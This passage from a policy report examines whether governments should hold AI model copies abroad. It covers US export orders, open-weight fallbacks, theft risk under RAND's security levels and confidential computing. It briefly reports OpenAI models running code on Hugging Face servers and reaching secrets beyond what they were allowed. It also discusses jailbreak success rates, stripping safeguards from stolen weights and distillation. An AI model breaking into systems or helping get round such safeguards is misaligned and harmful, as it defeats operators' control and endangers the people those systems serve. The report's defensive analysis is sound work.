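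The rule also affects where a government can host a replica, because it adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. A government looking for a host in Southeast Asia may therefore find that American operators have the easiest access to chips. Those are also the operators that the American government can most easily order to stop.

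### Which copies would have survived the June order

A copy in a provider-run cloud region wouldn't have helped. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud lost it along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that Anthropic had to comply as the model's supplier, so it made no difference which cloud a customer used. The servers' location didn't matter either, because the order covered foreigners everywhere.

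An American order of this kind reaches every site the developer controls, so it belongs in c, the shared risk in the formula for losing every site. Ten regions on five continents would protect against it no better than one. A provider can promise to fight such an order in court, but it would probably have to comply during the case. The June controls lasted only 18 days, so a similar order could end before the court ruled.

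A copy on the customer's own machines would have done better if it could run without new keys or updates from Anthropic. Otherwise it would have stopped working when the next key was due.

A copy the customer could run entirely alone would have kept working after the order, because nobody in Washington could have stopped it remotely. But the customer would need at least the American government's tolerance to get such a copy and keep it lawfully, since sending it abroad is an export. The government could block the export in advance, or license it on condition that the developer keeps a way to switch the copy off.

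The June letter restricted exports, re-exports and transfers. A foreign ministry that had lawfully received its copy before the order and kept running it wouldn't obviously be doing any of these. But under Commerce's theory that giving someone access to a model is a release of it, each new foreign user might need an export licence. The developer would have to stop sending updates and might have to end the ministry's licence to use the model. The ministry could probably ignore Commerce's view of how it used the model on its own premises, as long as it didn't need more American chips.

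A copy kept as insurance against an American cutoff order only has to be outside American control, and the customer's own capital is usually the best place for it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend running the fallback in the home jurisdiction. But a copy at home may not survive a war, so Estonia, which worries about invasion, would also want a second independent copy in a distant country like Luxembourg. It would have to consider whether Luxembourg would keep supplying power if the United States asked it to stop. Luxembourg's treaty with Estonia bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the server room, but Luxembourg depends on the same ally and chip suppliers as Estonia.

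### Open-weight models as a hedge

An open-weight model avoids most of these problems, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) suggests that China supports open models partly because the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. The best open models trail the best closed ones, but a ministry that uses a model to draft letters or sort applications may not notice the difference.

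The political risk is mainly about future models. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, and the Chinese government may not let companies keep publishing everything. According to Cheung and Wang, Beijing is moving towards a system in which companies release basic models freely, submit the most advanced ones for a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones in China. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft would cover running models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

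China's draft would therefore treat a copy abroad as an export but not remote use, the same distinction American lawyers thought applied before June. That helps Chinese companies that sell foreigners remote use of their models, and hurts foreigners who want an independent copy. The draft would not restrict technology that is already public, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, so the proposal had not stopped major releases by then. If China did end them, a government with K3 on its own drives would still have it, but would fall further behind every year.

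The United States could also make open models harder to use. In July, after reports that American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, companies including Nvidia and Meta signed Microsoft's letter defending open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Woodward and Rogoyski report, citing Axios, that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite case in Washington that week. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

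Restrictions on American companies would hurt a foreign government mainly if it rented an open model from an American cloud. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves and keep enough chips to run them, since another government can cut off a hosting service as easily as access to a closed model. For the price of a few drives a year, a ministry could download every good open model as it appears and decide later which ones justify the cost of chips.

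### Guarantees, fallbacks and the example of GPS

Woodward and Rogoyski think that almost no country can avoid dependence by building its own leading model. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for such models and produced all 50 of the top-ranked ones. The cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate a programme has to spend over 40 times as much after three years to keep up. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

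They recommend several layers of protection instead. Governments should negotiate access guarantees with the producer states, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Important services should have two independent suppliers, preferably one from each producer state, plus an open-weight fallback at home that operators regularly practise switching to. Small countries should pool their computing power, and all of them should train people who can run and test models. They also recommend ordinary cybersecurity, which they think buys more safety per pound than training models does.

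Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic machines for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. This is far more than the rent for one replica of Kimi K3 because it would pay for a national service with many users. Adapting an open model to a national language would cost a few million more.

Some countries would find it awkward to have a supplier from each producer state. The UAE accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology, and a European defence ministry is unlikely to send its files to a Chinese provider. Such countries would have to use an open-weight model on their own machines as both the second supplier and the fallback.

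*American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), by Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, approaches the problem from the seller's side. Scanlon and Chilukuri define sovereignty as "continuity under crisis" rather than control over where the servers are. They point to the UAE, where rules that kept data in the country made it harder for customers to recover after the Iranian strikes, and to the French company OVH, which lost the data of thousands of customers in a 2021 fire in Strasbourg because it had no backup elsewhere. They conclude that because American companies have data centres in many countries, they can offer resilience that domestic ones typically can't.

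This definition is sensible for fires and missiles. But in April, Scanlon and Chilukuri suggested that fears of American "kill switches" might be overblown. In June the crisis was an American order, and spreading an American company's service over many countries gave it no advantage. By their own definition, a country that depends entirely on such a service isn't sovereign. Their proposal to promote American open-weight models is stronger. Foreign governments could run these models on their own, and CNAS would promote only models that have passed rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities.

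Woodward and Rogoyski compare the risk of losing access to AI with the earlier risk of losing access to GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility persuaded Europe to build Galileo, China to build BeiDou, and Russia to revive its own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe went ahead despite decades of alliance with the United States. They conclude that allies never fully believe assurances of continued access, and that the problem is worse for AI because private firms also have obligations to shareholders and creditors.

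The comparison with satellite navigation supports having a fallback more than building a rival. A navigation satellite works for a decade or so, and Galileo doesn't need several times as much money every year to remain useful. A European model as good as Fable 5, by contrast, would have been out of date within months. Governments can follow the example of modern phones, which use several countries' satellites at once and keep working if one system fails.

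The GPS example is also somewhat at odds with the plan to negotiate guarantees. If allies don't believe assurances, it isn't obvious why they should spend diplomatic effort getting more of them. Guarantees would probably help most in a case like June 2026, when Washington had no quarrel with most foreign users and could have exempted allies if it had had a procedure for doing so. They would help much less if the American government wanted to pressure the country concerned.

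The events of June 2026 may have been a one-off, since the government reversed the order within weeks and a long ban would have damaged the American AI industry. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in late June is some evidence for this. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave the model only to a small group of partners, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* and Mayer Brown.

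### The case for being able to withdraw a model

A producer state can reply that its power to withdraw a model protects everyone, including the countries that resent that power. Testers don't find every dangerous ability, or every way around the safeguards, before a model's release. If the developer runs all the copies, it can repair or withdraw the model everywhere at once. In June, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a separate program that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. An independent copy in a foreign ministry would have lacked the classifier until somebody carried in an update, which a ministry that mistrusted Washington might have refused.

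Although Anthropic was the target of the order, it said that day that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Days earlier, according to Rozenshtein, Amodei had called for a power to block models that outside testers find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

The argument is strong for a model that could help someone break into a power grid, but much weaker for one that sorts permit applications. It also assumes that the government will use the power for safety. The June letter gave no details of the security concern, so a foreign customer could not tell whether it was a safety recall or a political quarrel. Woodward and Rogoyski add that allied defenders need the same abilities that make a model dangerous, such as finding unknown software flaws. They want producer states that restrict access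 to keep it open for allied security agencies and infrastructure operators. The exemptions of 26 June were a step in this direction, but the organisations that regained access to Mythos that day were American.

The June order did not apply to Opus 4.8, which suggests a possible compromise. A government could use the newest model over the internet while relations are good, and keep an independent copy of an older one that has been on sale for a year without serious trouble. The producer state would lose the power to withdraw the older model, but it had shown little wish to do so. The ministry would have a working model immediately after a cutoff.

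## How extra copies add to the risk of theft and misuse

A ministry that can run a model without its developer's help has little to fear from a cutoff, but the developer can no longer monitor that copy or take it back. Critics of hosting abroad argue that every site holding the weights gives a thief more ways in, and that a foreign site adds some that a domestic site doesn't have. They add that a thief needs to succeed at only one site and can then use the stolen model, and that the owner can't undo the theft.

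Each step is at least partly right for a hot replica of a closed model. The reasoning is much weaker for an encrypted backup, which a thief can't use without the keys. Critics also worry that a host or customer who has the model lawfully could misuse it.

### RAND's scale for attackers and defences

People who work on this problem usually describe it with a scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at a company's weights ("attack vectors") in nine categories. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these against real organisations, though usually to steal something else.

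RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop the matching class of attacker and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Basic encryption, and a log of who has had access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, with monitoring of every copy |
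| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Dedicated machines, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | The everyday operations of leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers |

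In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. SL5 also puts security ahead of availability. For example, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in the service. An emergency copy needs nearly the opposite policy, so an owner who wants a dependable hot replica abroad will probably have to accept less than SL5.

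From SL2 upwards, RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, and calls this a prerequisite for many other protections. One of the 38 attack vectors it lists is "additional (less secure) copies" of sensitive data. RAND warns that a thief can take the weights from such a copy even if the rest of the owner's security is comprehensive.

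This advice supports the critics, but it doesn't rule out a second site. A limited number can be more than one, and the warning concerns copies that are less protected than the rest. RAND also considered models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises, and treated them as something to secure rather than forbid.

The number of people with access is a harder problem. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it cuts this number drastically, perhaps to a few dozen or fewer. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. A site that always has two engineers on duty needs about ten in total to cover nights, weekends and holidays. If all ten can reach the weights, a single foreign site could use up much of a limit of a few dozen people.

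### What a foreign site adds

A new site enlarges the attack surface, which is everything an attacker can try to get in through. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The size of the increase depends on what is new about the site. RAND scored its attack vectors by type of attacker, not by location, so the second and third columns of this table are inferences from its categories.

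| Category of attack | What a second site at home adds | What a foreign site adds on top |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | More machines to keep patched | Slower patches, if the site is offline or updates need an export licence |
| Stealing passwords and other credentials | More people with logins | Staff whom the owner knows less well |
| Undermining the login system itself | Little, if both sites use the same one | Products that local rules may require |
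| Getting round security altogether | Another copy that may be less secure | Mistakes that are harder to notice from far away |
| Attacks specific to AI | Little, since the model is the same | New groups of users who can question the model |
| Eavesdropping and access to closed networks | Another line to tap | Lines that cross other countries |
| Physical access | Another building | Police and soldiers whom the owner doesn't control |
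| Suppliers | A few new ones | Local builders, maintenance firms and telecoms companies |
| Bribery, blackmail and planted employees | More people to approach | People who live under the host's laws |

Some of these additions are modest. For example, an owner that installs the same machines and login system in both places gives a thief few new technical flaws to exploit. The biggest differences are in the last three rows. An owner can send its own engineers abroad, but the guards and electricians will probably be local, and the owner may have no good way to check their backgrounds. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk anywhere.

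Suppliers add risk too, because a thief can start with whichever company has the weakest defences. Fireworks, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the second began at an outside cloud provider that hosted some of its research machines. The intruders reached the machines through that provider and obtained billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. A company that opens a site in another country usually must take on at least one new supplier of this kind.

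Hosts also differ widely in how well they protect what customers send them. In 2026, attackers stole users' prompts for months from three companies that run AI models for others, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The security company Dragos tested this problem by sending about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained a unique web address and decoy login details, and strangers later visited the addresses and used the logins (BagheeraAltered, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, 2026).

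These cases are weak evidence about how often thieves could steal weights, because they concern prompts, which a thief can often find in a log without access to the model's weights. But they suggest that a government shouldn't take a hosting company's security on trust, especially if it can't easily send inspectors.

A site abroad faces a threat from its host government that a site at home doesn't face in the same way. Most of RAND's analysis is about foreign states working secretly from a distance, but RAND also warns that organisations will find it significantly harder to secure weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power within their own borders. A host can tap the site's lines, delay engineers' visas or put pressure on an employee whose family lives nearby. A treaty can forbid much of this, although Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg gives no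 immunity to staff.

A developer's own government has similar powers over its sites at home. When an American company puts weights in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati authorities could get at them as well as the American ones. How much this matters depends on whether the host wants the model. Luxembourg probably has little use for a stolen copy of a model that its banks can already buy access to, whereas a country trying to build its own leading model might want the weights very much.

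### One weak site is enough

Suppose each site has its own yearly probability of theft, p₁ to pₙ, and that what happens at one site has no effect on the others. The owner avoids theft only if every site does. The probability that someone steals the weights from at least one site is therefore:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Extra sites protect a model against destruction because only one copy has to survive, but they also make theft more likely, since a thief who steals a copy from any site takes the model out of its owner's control.

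| Sites | Chance of theft in one year | Chance over three years |
|---|---|---|
| One site at 2% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Two sites at 2% | 4.0% | 11.4% |
| Five sites at 2% | 9.6% | 26.1% |
| A home site at 2% and a foreign site at 10% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

The percentages are illustrative, since nobody seems to have published a yearly probability of theft for a real site. But the last two rows show that one poorly secured site can add more risk than four well-secured ones. An owner with the sites in the bottom row should spend its next security budget at the foreign site. Halving the risk there would reduce the yearly total from 11.8% to 6.9%, while halving the risk at home would only reduce it to 10.9%.

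In reality, the sites' risks aren't independent, because most owners would use the same serving software and login system everywhere, and perhaps the same administrators. Suppose that half of each site's 2% risk comes from weaknesses that all the sites share. A thief who exploits a shared weakness gets the model whether there is one site or five, so extra sites don't add to that half of the risk. The total yearly risk for five sites would then be 5.9% instead of 9.6%. If the sites shared every weakness, the total would stay at 2% regardless of the number of sites.

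Using different cloud companies and software across sites protects better against a single event that disables every site, but it also gives a thief several systems to try. An owner should therefore vary its sites only if it fears an outage more than theft.

Connections between sites can raise the risk above what the formula implies. If administrators manage both sites over one network, an intruder who gets into the weaker site may be able to reach the stronger one, so the foreign site raises the risk at home too. The owner can largely prevent this by giving the sites separate administrators and no permanent link. Model weights suit this arrangement because they don't change between releases.

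An intelligence agency that wants a particular model would also probably concentrate on the least secure of five sites rather than spread its efforts evenly. If the risk of theft is 2% at one site and 10% at another, a single well-informed attacker would have about a 10% chance of success, close to the formula's answer.

The formula also gives every copy the same value, but OpenAI's service in the UAE has lagged behind its newest models, so a thief who broke in there might get only an older model. Keeping the newest model at home and an older one abroad reduces the loss from a theft abroad, but not the probability of one.

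How much risk another site adds also depends on how many there are already. By the same formula, a company with weights in 20 data centres at 2% each has a yearly risk of 33.2%, and a twenty-first site raises it to 34.6%. A ministry that goes from one copy to two roughly doubles its risk. The critics' argument is therefore strongest against an owner whose weights are in only one or two well-guarded places, and weaker against a cloud company that already runs them on several continents.

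### A new site abroad compared with an old one at home

Supporters of copies abroad can reply that a foreign site isn't necessarily less secure than a domestic one. A new site can start with modern hardware, a small staff and no old connections to office computers. A specialist host may guard its building better than a ministry guards its own. South Korea's auditors blamed part of the damage in Daejeon on an unregistered contractor's illegal electrical work, so a government can't assume that a site is well run just because it is domestic.

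This is a good reason to move a copy but a weaker reason to add one. Suppose the old domestic site has a 5% yearly risk and a new foreign one has 1%. Running both raises the yearly risk to about 6%. Running only the foreign site lowers it to 1%, but leaves the owner with a single site in a country it doesn't govern.

The owner could also use the project to improve its defences at home. If it brought the domestic site up to the foreign site's standard, their combined risk would be about 2%, well below the original 5%. This seems the best answer to the critics, and it is realistic if building a foreign site forces the owner to write down its security rules and pay outsiders to test them. It fails if the foreign site takes money and skilled staff away from the domestic one.

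### Known thefts and the state of the defences

There is little direct evidence about how often weight theft occurs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) reports no confirmed, publicly documented cases as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since.

RAND nevertheless counts at least one leak, and perhaps two, of models that were then among the best in the world, citing a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both models leaked after the companies had shared them with outsiders, not through break-ins. Meta had given its weights to researchers who applied for them, and somebody put them online within about a week. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

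These two leaks are probably a better guide to the risks of hosting abroad than a burglary, because in both cases the developer had given a copy to someone else. But neither company treated the weights as its most valuable secret. Meta was sharing its model widely, and Mistral described its leaked model as old. A developer sending a closed model abroad today would presumably be stricter about who can copy it.

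The lack of known thefts is some reassurance about well-guarded sites. Suppose the leading developers had run 50 sites between them for two years. If each site had a 10% yearly risk of theft, the chance of no thefts at all would be about 1 in 38,000. With a 2% yearly risk, it would be 13%. Taken at face value, the record is hard to reconcile with a typical risk of 10%, but not with one of 2%.

The record may be incomplete, however. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most intrusions by sophisticated groups go undiscovered for years. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

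Evidence about the developers' defences is also thin. In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart (2025, *Security*) estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that the most advanced might be taking some SL4 measures. Others seemed to be much further behind, and some researchers still had weights on their laptops. Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people working out how companies could reach SL5, so the estimate is well informed, but it is one person's view and more than a year old.

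The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders (roughly SL3), while others have made no public commitment. Research suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Respondents ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the most important priority. The paper argues that leading laboratories face state threats that no company can handle alone. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that would profit from the paper's recommendations, but their conclusion on this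 point agrees with RAND's.

If Thiergart's estimate still holds, a foreign site built to SL3 would be about as secure as a typical developer's own. It would become the least secure site once the developer moved its others to SL4, unless the contract required the host to upgrade too. Few hosts will want to pay for that, and a government that only wants a backup may not either.

### AI models that break into networks

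The risk of theft may be rising at every site, because AI models have become much better at breaking into networks. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two recent OpenAI models had beaten its hardest test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months building and securing the network. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, this one had no planted way in.

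In a UK cyber test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A model first completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

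The test was easier than a real theft in some ways. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A thief would also have to get a terabyte or more out of the building unnoticed. And some targets are still too hard. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges but none of the "Elite" ones.

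The institute also ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Someone who stole the weights could remove those safeguards, so the test is a fairly good guide to what a thief could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, including breaking into other places that store weights. The results don't show what an ordinary customer can do with the safeguards on.

Such break-ins have also happened outside simulations. In 2026, OpenAI's models ran code on 41 servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and accessed hundreds of secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

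The main consequence for hosting abroad is that some attackers may be growing more capable than their RAND class implies. A criminal group that could once defeat only SL2 may soon be able to rent or steal some of the skill needed to defeat SL3. Sites with ordinary corporate defences would suffer most, and a small foreign data centre is more likely to be one of them than a leading laboratory's main site is.

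OpenAI argues that the same models help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them quickly, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A site with a large security team and automatic updates should benefit from this. A disconnected foreign site that gets its updates on a drive every few months would benefit much less, though the lack of a connection also keeps out many attackers.

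### What a thief can do with the weights

A company can't disable stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password. It may be able to interrupt a theft while the file is still being transferred, which is the purpose of the SL4 limits on how fast data can leave. Once the thief has the whole file, the company can only try to find out who took it and prepare for the consequences.

The consequences of a theft depend partly on the thief. An intelligence agency would probably keep a stolen model to itself, because publishing it would reveal the break-in and give rivals the model. A criminal group might sell copies, and a disgruntled employee might post the file publicly online. All three thefts are irreversible, but the last would spread the capability furthest.

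Running a stolen model isn't a big obstacle for an organised thief. Renting enough chips to run Kimi K3 costs about $8,000 a week. A larger closed model would need more chips, and the thief would have to write or steal software to serve it, which could take weeks. This is still far cheaper than training a comparable model.

The critics are therefore right on this point about states and well-organised criminals. An amateur who came across the file would have more trouble using it, but could pass it to someone more capable. The theft remains harmful as long as the model can do things that freely available models can't.

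### Misuse of a lawful copy

A host or customer can also misuse a model that it holds lawfully. The developer's defences against theft don't prevent this, because the developer has already given the user access. Preventing misuse therefore depends on who controls the safeguards.

Some safeguards come with the weights. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's training, it refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards depend on knowing who the user is. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, and the company monitors more of the context of what those users do.

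A disconnected copy would still have its trained refusals, but OpenAI couldn't see its users or flag any of them. The 8.5% of requests that got through would then matter more, because a user could keep trying new jailbreaks without OpenAI finding out, whereas an online customer who did so would risk losing the account.

A customer that runs the machines can also switch off any separate programs that filter requests and answers. If it has the unencrypted weights, it can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. It may have a legitimate reason to do this. For example, refusals get in the way of a national cyber agency that uses the model to study malicious software. But the agency, or another part of the same government, can then use the retrained model for attacks.

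The developer can forbid this by contract, but it may never learn of a breach if the customer controls the logs. The two sides may also disagree about what counts as misuse. A government might consider mass surveillance a lawful use of a model it has paid for, even if the developer's policy forbids it. Anthropic and the Pentagon couldn't agree on terms of use even though both are American, and a developer has less influence over a foreign ministry whose access it can't cut off.

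Customers can also copy much of what a model can do without access to its weights, by training another model on its answers. RAND includes this method, called distillation, among its 38 attack vectors. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six companies based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

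Distillation needs only ordinary access to the model, so keeping the weights at home doesn't prevent it. A copy abroad makes little difference if the developer still manages the accounts, because it can look for suspicious volumes of queries and block the accounts sending them. The developer can't do either at a disconnected site, so the customer could run the model day and night to produce training data for a domestic competitor. The developer would see no sign of this until the competitor released its product.

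Developers can choose their customers, which gives them a protection against misuse that they lack against theft. A company can give an independent copy to a government with functioning courts and a free press, and offer others only remote access. Careful selection probably prevents more misuse than any licence clause, though it won't prevent every abuse, and governments sometimes change during a contract.

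### Seizure by an army or a host government

The physical attacks on RAND's list include armed break-ins and military takeovers. No army or government is known to have seized a leading AI model. The Iranian drones that hit Amazon's buildings in the Gulf destroyed data but gave Iran none of it. To seize a model, a state needs troops where the model is hosted or the power to give orders there.

An invading army that captured the site might not get a usable model. If the staff cut the power in time, the weights would disappear from the machines' memory, leaving only encrypted files that the army couldn't read without the keys. It would still have captured valuable chips. This protection depends on frightened staff acting quickly and on the keys being stored somewhere else.

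A host government could take over a site while keeping it running. It could leave the power on, order the local staff to continue working and present the takeover as a nationalisation or an emergency measure. If the machines already had the decryption keys, the model would go on answering questions for the government. Legal immunity forbids such a seizure but can't physically prevent it.

The history of nationalised industries is only partly reassuring. When Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, Britain withdrew its technicians and kept buyers away, and production collapsed. A seized model needs far fewer technicians and no foreign buyers. The developer could still withhold updates, and its government could withhold new chips, a serious threat to a country like the UAE that wants many more. But a host that expected to lose its chip supply anyway, such as one already in conflict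 with the United States, would have less reason not to seize the model.

A copy abroad can sometimes make seizure less likely. If an invader were approaching Tallinn, Estonian officials could wipe the machines there without losing the model, provided there was another copy in Luxembourg. Otherwise, they would have to choose between destroying the only copy and risking its capture.

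## Keeping control of a copy held abroad: encryption, keys and hardware

Encryption protects a stored copy against almost anyone, including the host or an invading army, as long as the keys are kept elsewhere. A running copy is much harder to protect because the machine abroad has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Methods of computing on encrypted data, which would avoid this, are still too slow for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). The owner's control therefore depends on which machine decrypts the weights and who can give it the key.

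### One copy from shipment to first answer

Suppose a developer sends a closed 1-terabyte model to a data centre in Luxembourg to serve ministries in Estonia. "The host" here means both the company that runs the data centre and the Luxembourg authorities who could give it orders.

The developer first encrypts the file at home, without involving the host, using a random key that is typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long. The key is short enough to write on a card, so the developer has much less to guard. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can defeat a model's confidentiality, so a forgotten unencrypted copy at home would make the other precautions pointless.

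The file then travels over a cable or on a drive. Anyone who handles it can delay, destroy or copy it, but can't read it. The developer can also send a fingerprint of the file, a short number calculated from its contents, so that the receiving machine can detect any change.

Once the file is in storage, the host can see its size and can copy or delete it. A copy is useless without the key, but the host could keep it for years in case the key leaks. Changing the key after a leak wouldn't help the developer, because the old key would still open the host's copy.

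To run the model, the developer needs a machine in Luxembourg that it can trust more than it trusts the machine's owner. Normally, whoever administers a server can read its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this with hardware. The chips set up a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which neither the administrator nor the server's main operating system can read. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the processor encrypts this area's memory with keys that the host's software never has. The hardware also encrypts traffic between the processor and the accelerators, and among the accelerators.

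The developer can't inspect the machine in person, so it relies on remote attestation. NVIDIA puts a secret signing key into each accelerator at the factory. When the machine starts, the hardware takes fingerprints of the software it has loaded and signs a report of them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the accelerator itself runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The host could still load different software that secretly copies the weights, but the fingerprints in the report would not match the ones the developer expects.

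NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the key reaches the machine. A program in the protected area requests the model's key from a key server and sends it the signed report. The key server forwards the report to a checking service, which compares it with a list of approved measurements and can also use the chip makers' services to validate the hardware. If the checks pass, the key server delivers the key into the protected area. The host carries these messages but can't read them. For an American developer, delivering the key is the step that can require an export licence.

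The protected machine then decrypts the weights and loads them into the accelerators. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* says the host controls whether the machine starts and stays available, but never receives unencrypted weights, keys, prompts or answers. The host can still measure how much electricity the machine uses.

Finally, the machine encrypts each answer and sends it to Tallinn. The host can see when answers leave and roughly how long they are, and can cut the connection. Users can read the answers, so encryption doesn't stop them from saving the answers to train an imitation model.

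The protection slows the model only a little. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, reports in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* that a model with 397 billion parameters lost about 1% to 8% of its speed, depending on the number of users and the length of their requests. Earlier studies cited in *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) found overheads of 10% to 20%. An emergency service could afford the extra accelerators needed to make up for these losses. A site with 64 accelerators would need six more for a loss of 8%, or 16 more for a loss of 20%.

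### What commercial chips leave unprotected

Commercial confidential computing is designed to stop dishonest administrators and intruders who have taken over the host's software. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that its designers do not plan for physical attacks. This is a serious gap for a copy held abroad, because the host owns the building and can open the machines. Researchers broke several commercial designs in 2025. A developer can reasonably rely on this hardware to stop a curious technician, but not a host government with a good laboratory and plenty of time.

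Sources disagree about whether such a laboratory could read the weights in an accelerator's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that NVIDIA's H100 leaves its main memory unencrypted and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts it. Jain and colleagues say that both generations only control access to the memory and leave the weights in it readable. Before sending its best model abroad, a developer should get NVIDIA to confirm in writing whether Blackwell encrypts its main memory.

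It may have trouble checking the answer. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece the design together from scattered documents and could only speculate about some components. It also found weaknesses, which were reported to NVIDIA. Users of the system therefore have to take a good deal on trust from one American company.

Models too large for one machine are harder to protect. NVIDIA's newer machines protect up to eight accelerators working together, but Jain and colleagues note that this protection doesn't cover the ordinary network between racks. On H200 chips, Kimi K3 needs at least two machines, so the operator would have to encrypt the traffic between them separately. K3 would fit in one protected machine with eight of the newer B300 chips, which have over 2 terabytes of memory in total.

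None of these measures keeps the service running, which is their biggest gap for continuity. NVIDIA says the operator can disrupt a protected workload by refusing to start it or shutting it down. Confidential computing lets a developer hide its weights from the host, but the customer still depends on the host's goodwill or on a treaty.

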